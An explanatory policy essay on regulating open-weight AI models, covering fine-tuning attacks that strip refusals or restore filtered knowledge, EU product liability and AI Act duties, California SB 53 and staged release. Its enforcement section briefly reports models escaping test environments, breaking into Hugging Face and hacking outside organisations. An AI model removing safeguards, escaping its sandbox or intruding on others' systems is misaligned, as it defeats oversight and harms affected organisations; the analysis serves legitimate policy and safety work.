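| $10,000 | 2,000 | 54% | Fail |

Rowan passes at $1,000 and fails at $10,000. An attacker with $10,000 could rent a machine with eight such chips for about ten days. A small company could afford that, and the attacker OpenAI imagined had at least a hundred times that budget. A pass at $1,000 means a hobbyist working alone would probably fail to restore the missing knowledge. It gives little protection once a better-funded team has restored it and shared the result.

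The regulator should therefore base the test budget on what the most capable likely modifier could spend, which for a frontier model might be a million dollars or more. The test would then cost about as much as the attack. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a model could afford this, but a university group could not. A regulator could reserve the full test for models near the frontier, since Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for those well below it.

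The ability condition can also change the verdict. Suppose that with $1,000 the inspector also made a derivative that scored 47% on virology but kept only 75% of Rowan's general knowledge. It does not count under the 90% rule, but if the regulator had required only 70%, Rowan would have failed at $1,000. A strict condition can hide a real danger, because someone who wants help only with virology may not care that the model has become worse at history and law. When Hossain and colleagues allowed models to lose 20% of their knowledge score instead of 10%, the harm scores rose further.

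Hossain and colleagues' results show how much a model's measured safety depends on the strength of the attack. They tested a Qwen model with a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. The ordinary model had a harm score of 0.56, while a version with a defence called Booster, which they had tuned against that attack, scored only 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.07 and badly mislead a buyer who didn't ask how strong the attack was.

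A passing result also becomes less reassuring over time. If the price of computing halves, the $10,000 attack on Rowan would cost $5,000, and better fine-tuning methods could lower the cost further. The published weights remain the same, so a regulator would have to leave a margin for attacks that are still unaffordable or that nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether the test is a product rule or a process rule

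The pass mark for Rowan is a product rule, like the ignorance rule. It has to specify an attacker, but that doesn't make it a process rule, just as specifying the car's speed doesn't make a braking test a process rule.

A duty to carry out the test is a process rule, since nobody can tell from the weights whether a model was tested. A company that tests Rowan, sees the 54% and publishes it anyway has fulfilled the duty to test but broken the product rule. A company could also skip the test and publish a model that would have passed. Meta's programming model could be an example, since Meta has not reported how it behaves after malicious fine-tuning.

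The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which other models people can already download, so the same file could add a serious risk if released in January and almost none if released in June. Marginal risk doesn't fit well as either a property of the weights or a duty of the developer, since an inspector cannot determine it from the file alone and the developer cannot control it by working more carefully.

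Even a pure product rule for open weights needs some process rules. Testing has to happen before the weights are public, when only the developer has them, so the developer must run the test itself or give an inspector full access. It must also publish the same file that was tested. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss with abilities similar to those of the released model. That is reasonable for research, but a legal standard would need proof that the tested and published files were identical, which a checksum could provide.

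Thinking Machines compares this kind of testing to crash tests for cars. The comparison works best if everyone knows the speed, the barrier and the injury limit in advance. Anyone with enough money can now fine-tune gpt-oss and repeat much of OpenAI's measurement, but they can't check OpenAI's conclusion without knowing the threshold it used for High capability.

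## Open weights as a product in liability law

A regulator would apply a pass mark like Rowan's before a model's release, whereas product liability law applies after somebody has been hurt, when a court has to decide whether the product's maker must pay. In the European Union, this law will expressly cover software, including AI systems, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The rules are too new for any court to have applied them to published weights, and lawyers disagree about several of the most important terms.

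### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. Strict product liability does not require this. If the handle of a kettle snaps and someone is scalded, that person has to prove only the defect, the injury and the link between them. The manufacturer must then pay damages even if its manufacturing process was exemplary. Strict liability therefore depends on the condition of the product, whereas negligence law, like process rules, is concerned with conduct.

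The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that manufacturers are strictly liable because they finish a good before anyone else uses it, and so have the chance to remove defects beforehand. Published weights fit this reasoning well, because the developer has finished its work by the time it uploads the file.

The new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive. Its articles are binding, and its recitals help courts interpret them. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. They can claim for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

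OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, so the old directive governs the original release. The new directive does not settle whether a copy someone downloads in 2027 is a new product. But if a company substantially modifies gpt-oss in 2027 and sells the result, that derivative is a new product.

A model doesn't have to be downloadable to count as a product. The directive covers software that people use over a network, though not services as such. The European Law Institute suggests distinguishing products from services by who uses the software, meaning who chooses it, decides when to run it, types the prompts and checks the output. People who drive their own car are using a product, but a taxi passenger is buying a service. On this test, a chatbot on a company's website is a product because the customer operates it.

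### Software or information

Weights supplied alone are less clearly software, because a weights file does nothing until a separate program loads it. The directive does not define software, and its recitals exclude "information", such as the content of e-books, and "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that its file is likewise only data read by someone else's program.

The definition of "product" gives this argument some support. It lists digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer, separately from software. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to do this if every data file that controls a machine were already software. Weights resemble these files in holding information that a machine follows, but the category covers only files for making tangible items.

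The opposing argument is that an e-book informs a reader, whereas weights determine what a program does. The recitals list AI systems as software, and an AI system without its weights does nothing useful. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, reads "software" as a technology-neutral term that lawmakers deliberately left undefined. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg interpret the directive as covering AI models as well as AI systems. However, the recitals mention only systems, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act does not clearly define a model.

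Courts will probably treat weights as software, especially if the developer publishes them with the code needed to run them. Even if they don't, they might hold the developer liable as the maker of a defective component. In February 2026, Germany's federal government sent parliament a bill to implement the directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Its explanatory memorandum notes that the maker of a defective component can be liable even if the component is not itself a product. Weights built into an app could be such a component.

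Developers might also argue that a model's answers are information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, reported that AI companies might rely on this ruling. The European Law Institute would let them rely on it only where a system displays somebody else's text unchanged. When a system generates the harmful advice itself, its own functioning caused the injury. Language models generate most of their output themselves, so *Krone* would rarely protect developers.

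### When free software is commercial

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A developer of open weights is exempt only if the weights meet both conditions.

The recitals describe free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and being free for users to use, modify and redistribute. Weights have no exact equivalent of source code. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies the same problem in a similar exemption in the AI Act. Most open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek, do not qualify as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, but if the term only means downloadable weights, very capable models could escape scrutiny.

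Under the directive, a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, for example as part of a sponsorship campaign. Uploading open-source software to a public repository does not normally count as supplying it on the market unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model and sells nothing is therefore probably exempt, while a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services probably is not. A company that gives away weights mainly to weaken a competitor is harder to classify, because it has a business motive but no related sales.

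A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead of the volunteer who wrote it. A start-up that builds an app on the university's model therefore bears all the liability for the model's defects.

### The safety people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can acquire new features after sale. The European Law Institute notes that the software's behaviour may be enough to show a defect, so a claimant need not find a mistake in the code. An injury does not always prove a defect, because the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety.

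A model that gives dangerous advice to ordinary users could clearly be defective. It is much less certain that a model is defective because other people can easily remove its refusals. A claimant could argue that developers know this will happen, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with weakened safeguards. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss model card would therefore not protect a developer by itself. The defence for defects that nobody could have discovered would not protect the developer either, because this weakness is well known.

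The developer could answer that no one has yet found a way to make refusals last, and that the public can hardly be entitled to something no developer can supply. It could add that its model was safe in the form it published. One recital describes foreseeable use as including what "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" could lead to. That covers removing refusals to write crime fiction, but not building a weapon. The developer has the stronger case on refusals. Its case is weaker on dangerous knowledge that it could have filtered out of the training data.

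The developer's conduct can still matter as evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents and will presume a defect if it refuses. Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, warn that breaching mandatory safety requirements under other EU laws, including the AI Act, also creates a presumption of defect. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

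### Control after publication

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect was caused by something within its control, whether software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can supply software updates.

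A hosted model stays within the developer's control, so the developer is liable for faults that appear later. If the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had caused a recognised psychological injury under these rules, OpenAI could not have avoided liability by showing that an update caused the fault.

Developers of open weights can publish a corrected version at any time, so in a literal sense they never lose the ability to supply updates. Bertuzzi quotes the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objecting that this idea of control ignores how people develop and deploy software. The recitals, however, excuse a manufacturer when installing a security update is beyond its control, for example because the owner ignores the update. On a sensible reading, a developer that learned of a dangerous fault and did nothing would be exposed to liability, but one that published a fix would not be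 liable merely because some users kept the old file. The directive contains no duty to supply updates, but Freshfields, a law firm, thinks its rules on control might create one in practice.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. To decide whether a modification is substantial, courts look first to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

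Hacker and Holweg conclude that removing refusals by changing the weights is usually a substantial modification, however little computing it takes. They want courts to use the AI Act's definition, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under that Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. This would help victims only if the AI Act treated people who remove refusals as new providers. The Commission's guidelines on the Act rely on a computing threshold, and Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous modifications fall below it.

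The word "foreseen" causes another problem. A developer that runs a worst-case fine-tuning test, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, foresees that people may remove its safeguards. Read literally, the directive would then make it harder to hold the modifier responsible than if the developer had not run the test. The German bill avoids this problem by using *vorgesehen*, which is closer to "provided for", because a developer can predict that people will remove its safeguards without providing for it.

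### Firm A, Firm B and an injured user

Suppose that in 2027 a French company, Firm A, publishes a model's weights for free, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. Firm A earns money by hosting the model. The model refuses to recommend doses of prescription drugs for weight loss. Firm B, a Spanish company, fine-tunes the model to remove these refusals and sells a health-coaching app built on the modified version. The app tells a customer, Marta, to take ten times the safe dose of a weight-loss drug, and she suffers liver damage.

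Marta has suffered a personal injury, which the directive covers. Her claim against Firm B is strong. Firm B developed the app and is its manufacturer, whether or not it also became the manufacturer of the altered model. The public is entitled to expect that a health coach will not recommend an overdose, and a "not medical advice" line in the terms of service would not change that. A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part it did not alter, but here the alteration caused the defect. Firm B could ask the court to reduce the damages if Marta was at fault, perhaps because she ignored her doctor's instructions.

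Her claim against Firm A is harder. Firm A would first argue that it is exempt because it charged nothing for the weights and published them in a public repository. But the free model serves as advertising for its hosting business, so a court would probably find that Firm A supplied the weights commercially.

Marta would then have to show that Firm A's model was defective. Hacker and Holweg would allocate liability by testing the original model and the modified one. Suppose an expert asks each model Marta's questions 1,000 times. If the original recommends a dangerous dose twice and Firm B's version 600 times, Firm B's changes caused the harm and Firm B alone is liable. If the original does so 150 times, both firms may be liable, and Marta could recover the full amount from either. This comparison is easier with open weights than with a hosted model, because anyone could have kept an exact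 copy of the original.

Marta could also argue that the original was defective because its refusals were so easy to remove. The original's good test score would not help Firm A against that argument. Blaming Firm B would not help either, since a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced when a third party contributes to the harm. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. Marta would still have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect refusals to survive fine-tuning.

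Her last argument is that Firm A's licence gave everyone permission to modify the model, and Article 4(5) treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If the licence counts as authorisation or consent, Firm A cannot defend itself by showing that Firm B introduced the defect later. Firm B would also not become the model's manufacturer under Article 8(2), though it would remain the manufacturer of its app.

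The recitals support the opposite view, but not decisively. Under them, a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But that passage concerns components rather than modifications, and an open licence expressly grants permission. The German government makes the issue more prominent by replacing "outside the manufacturer's control" in the rule on modifiers with "without the manufacturer's consent". Its memorandum repeats the recital's examples but does not discuss open licences.

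A general licence should not count as consent to Firm B's changes. Firm A did not know that Firm B existed and could not have inspected or stopped its work, so it would be odd to say that Firm A controlled that work. Reading Article 4(5) literally would also make every commercial publisher of open-source software liable for whatever strangers did to it. Still, the literal reading favours Marta, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

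Firm A could protect itself by forbidding licensees to remove safeguards, so that Firm B's changes would clearly lack Firm A's consent. But according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a licence that withholds the right to modify does not count as free and open-source under the AI Act. A ban on one kind of modification might also disqualify a licence. Firm A would lose little under the product liability directive, since its hosting business probably rules out the open-source exemption there anyway, but it could lose the AI Act's exemption.

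Orrick, a law firm, also suggests that licences could state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. Such a clause may help Firm A in a dispute with Firm B, but it cannot defeat Marta's claim, because the directive does not let contracts limit liability towards an injured person.

Marta would probably sue Firm B and never need to settle most of these questions. They matter if Firm B is bankrupt or has disappeared, which is more likely for a small app company than for the developer of a large model.

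### What the directive does not cover

If Firm B had been a hobbyist who removed the refusals for fun and uploaded the result, the directive would probably not have applied, because the hobbyist would not have supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. The directive therefore provides little recourse against many of the people who make and share altered models, although a company that built such a model into a product would still be liable.

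Many kinds of harm also fall outside the directive, whoever causes them. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Nor does the directive cover damage to reputation, which was the subject of Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma. French courts have been more generous, and Michot and Kristensen cite a 2023 ruling under the old directive that allowed compensation for non-material losses from reputational damage. It is uncertain which national differences will survive.

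Product liability law could cover only some of the harm from a cyberattack. If criminals use an altered open-weight model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot claim for its lost records or income. A patient injured because equipment stopped working could claim, but would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The European Law Institute expects causation to be difficult even when a system's output merely prompts one person to make a harmful decision.

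For other harms, victims have to rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, then withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg expect national courts to ask what each company could reasonably have done, given its control over the system. They cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act once it knew its autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. A developer of open weights could act only on its own copies. IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* argues that Europe needs a hybrid system that covers professional negligence as well as product defects.

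### Product liability in the United States

American product liability law varies by state and developed around physical goods. A 1998 restatement of the law by the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, defines a product as tangible property. It also allows courts to apply the same rules to other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. According to the European Law Institute, American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

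Most of the recent cases concern social media and chatbots. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective or negligent design and for failing to warn users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him. Claimants usually argue both strict liability and negligence, so courts need not choose between judging the product and judging the company's conduct. Companies have settled many of these cases, and as of June 2026 few had reached a final appeal. Congress was then considering the AI LEAD Act, a bill on AI liability, and the American Law Institute was drafting principles on the subject.

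These lawsuits concern services that the companies run themselves. For open weights, an older line of cases about altered machinery may be more relevant. Hacker and Holweg quote a 1995 Ohio decision in which the court said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Under the 1998 restatement, however, a claimant generally has to identify a reasonable alternative design. If the claim is about a model's weapons knowledge, that design could be a model trained on filtered data, since filtering adds little to the cost of training. If the claim is about refusals, the claimant would have trouble naming a design that would still work after users modify the weights.

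## Rules on the developer's conduct before release

Product liability law lets people like Marta claim after they have been hurt. The European Union and California also have laws that apply before a developer releases a model. These laws put duties on the developer but don't set a safety standard for the weights. The US government and some developers have their own procedures.

### Duties on model providers in the European Union

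The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Uploading weights to a public repository for the first time counts as placing a model on the market. If Firm A uploads its weights to Hugging Face, the provider is Firm A, not Hugging Face.

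The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties that apply to all providers of such models:

- keep technical documentation, including details of training and testing, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
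- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

Developers of open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, on the reasoning that publishing the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, already makes a model transparent. Publication reveals little about the training data or copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects remain.

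To qualify, the provider must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that requires large companies to get separate permission does not qualify. The provider may place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, but the guidelines do not specify whether the provider may forbid people to remove safeguards. The provider may also sell optional services alongside the free model, so Firm A's hosting business would probably not disqualify it from this exemption, even though the same business probably makes its free weights a commercial product in liability law.

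The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models owe all five duties, even if the models are open-source. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

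Transparency was the reason for the exemption, but being able to inspect a model's weights does not stop a criminal with the same weights from causing large-scale harm. According to a recital of the Act, compliance measures may also be harder to carry out after an open-source model is released. Providers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends.

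A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove it from the systemic-risk category. If a company filtered all dangerous virology out of the training data for a very capable model, the model would stay in the category, and the filtering would count towards the company's duty to reduce risk.

### Preparing for a release that cannot be undone

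The Act states the systemic-risk duties broadly, and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice turns them into procedures. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

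Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and says which it will accept. It then tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office. Several of the detailed requirements matter especially for open weights:

- Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people who might realistically misuse it. For published weights, those people can fine-tune the model.
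- Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model. The Code gives fine-tuning as an example of an attack they should withstand.
- The company must leave a safety margin when it judges the risk, partly because people may disable its safeguards.

Together these rules come close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. They also make refusal training nearly worthless as a defence for a published model, since no known method makes refusals last. If a model would be unacceptably dangerous without its refusals, a signatory that applied the Code strictly would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private.

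The Code normally requires signatories to give independent researchers free access to a model after release. Publishing the weights makes this easier, because letting researchers download them is an accepted way to provide access. But it also makes serious incidents harder to report, because a developer may first learn from the news about an incident on someone else's computer.

### When a modifier takes on the duties

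The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a published model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's interpretation, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether training the modified model took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a modifier is then 10²⁵. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

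operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. If this model has 400 billion weights, its developer trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The table uses the same formula for several modifications, assuming examples of 1,000 tokens each.

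| Modification | Tokens processed | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 100 examples, each used five times | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 8 million times too small |
| Removing refusals with 10,000 examples, each used once | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 400,000 times too small |
| Restoring filtered biology with 300 million tokens, as in the longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models | 300 million | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | About 14,000 times too small |
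| Training that reaches the threshold | 4.2 trillion | 10²⁵ | Equal |

Some methods remove refusals by editing the weights directly, with almost no training, and would barely register on this scale.

If the modifier does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, the developer's secrecy would cut the modifier's threshold by two thirds. Even so, the biggest attack in the table would need more than 4,000 times as much computing to reach it.

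The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The high threshold exempts most businesses that adapt a model, such as a hospital that fine-tunes one on discharge letters. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate many smaller modifications, and removing refusals is among the easiest to predict.

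This division of responsibility is sensible before release but leaves a gap afterwards. A company that removes a dangerous model's refusals and sells the result has clearly increased the risk, yet it uses far less computing than the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the threshold is only an indicator and the underlying question is whether the risk changed significantly. But its FAQ presents the threshold as decisive. A hobbyist who shared the altered model for free would probably not be a provider in any case, since the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

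Heavier retraining can push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a university publishes an open-source model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, and a biology start-up trains it further with 3 × 10²⁴. The start-up has used more than a third of the original amount, so it becomes a provider. The Commission also counts the computing behind any weights that a developer builds on, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The start-up must therefore assess its model as a systemic-risk model, although the university never had to. However, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes.

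### Amendments and enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the rules for high-risk AI systems were postponed, but the duties on model providers continue to apply. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, so it can no longer use that power to extend the Code to companies that have not signed it.

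From 2 December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions must take into account that people may try to get round them "without significant technical modification".

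Fine-tuning could count as a significant technical modification because it changes the weights, or as an insignificant one because it can cost a few dollars and take minutes. This classification matters a great deal to developers of open image generators. After someone gets around the precautions, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the law lists open-source release as an example. Lawmakers therefore seem to have accepted that a developer can do less after publishing a model. The ban concerns AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies to weights published alone.

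The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension does not cover gpt-oss, which came out on 5 August 2025.

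The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish the full list. The public therefore can't tell which developers of open-weight models had to answer.

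The known enforcement disputes concern companies' control of their own models. That summer, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

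The disagreement arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, which suggests otherwise.

Whether the Commission can give orders before a model reaches the market could matter more for open weights than for the companies under investigation. The Commission can still order a provider to change or switch off a hosted model after release. If it can give such orders only once a model is on the market, its power over an open-weight model begins when the weights can no longer be retrieved. It would have been notified of a systemic-risk model in advance, but it might have to rely on persuasion to stop the release.

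### California's rules and the shutdown duty it dropped

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies in the same way to open and closed models. It covers frontier developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must address catastrophic risks in their published frameworks, including the risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The frameworks must also cover risks from the developers' internal use of their models.

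Before deploying a model, a large developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and the results of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report too. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

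Publishing weights counts as deployment, so a large developer has to produce the same documents whether it publishes a frontier model or hosts it. The main practical difference is in incident reporting, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. With open weights, the developer may discover it long after it happened, or never.

SB 53 does not set a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. The version of New York's RAISE Act awaiting the governor's decision in autumn 2025 went further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

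California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer cannot turn off a copy on someone else's computer, and users could remove any remote switch built into the software.

Lawmakers partly answered this objection before the final vote by limiting the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers of open models could then have complied, but the duty would have achieved little because it would not have covered anyone else's copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for regulation based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, mandatory annual outside audits, and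 penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost.

### A federal review that leaves out open weights

By August 2026, the US government was running a voluntary programme to review the safety of AI models. It had disclosed little about the programme, but the reviews apparently did not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a mistake, but thinks the government should still review them.

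The exclusion could have odd results. Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted Meta model, had altered another company's systems during a security test because an outside tester had set up the test wrongly. Meta intended at the time to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the review really excluded open weights, that decision would have exempted Muse Spark 1.2 from it. MacCarthy also points to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

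One argument for the exclusion is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services or distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. This comparison is weak because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what its customers are doing, and distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place.

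Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, which is a reason for reviewers to test what the model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also makes a review before release more useful, because nobody can add protections to the copies later.

Another objection is that the government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy quotes the AI writer Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them through cloud companies, both of which are subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where fewer people would use them.

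Banning a model would probably deter casual users and most businesses, but someone determined enough to plan a serious attack could still download the weights from a torrent site. The outcome also depends on when the review takes place. If an American developer submits its model before publishing the weights, no copies are circulating yet. If a Chinese company publishes first, an American reviewer can decide only whether platforms and businesses in the United States may offer the model. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to negotiate with China and to make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market.

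### Risk zones and staged release

Some developers of open-weight models have described how they decide whether to publish. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI issued in November 2026 sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risks are broadly acceptable both as published and after likely modifications, including the removal of its refusals. The developer can then publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risks are tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. A model is in the red zone if it exceeds a threshold for unacceptable risk, for example in helping with biological weapons, and the developer then suspends the release.

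Tse and colleagues judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by four factors: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. Publishing a model's weights expands both where it can run and who can misuse it, so a level of ability that is acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one.

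This approach allows the answer to change over time. If all companies that make DNA to order began screening for dangerous sequences, a biology model that had been too risky to publish might become acceptable. A change in the other direction is harder to deal with, because the developer cannot suspend the release of a published model that later turns out to belong in the red zone. Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the wider community in that case. They also advise developers to test a model again when they change how they release it, for example when a company that has hosted a model safely decides to publish its weights.

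The framework has no formula for combining the four factors, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones and both say they had followed it. It is also a set of recommendations that no regulator enforces.

Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's August 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first asked selected security partners to evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account rests on Z.AI's own statement, and Z.AI staff helped write the framework that cites it. The account also does not specify whether the partners could fine-tune the model. If they could only use it as supplied, they may have missed the dangers that publication adds.

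Thinking Machines says that at each stage a developer should choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. For example, a developer might offer fine-tuning on its own servers after API access and before publishing the weights. Each stage gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare, but they need access to a capable model to do so, and widening access also gives the model to more potential attackers. The company adds that the stages must be quick because lessons about defence soon become outdated as AI advances.

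Inkling and Inkling-Small were not among the most capable models available, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether they would add to the risk from existing open models. It also asked whether dangerous abilities would be easier to use because the models could handle images and sound, or because they were easy to customise and run. The second question partly addresses the problem that two models with the same test score may not be equally useful to an attacker.

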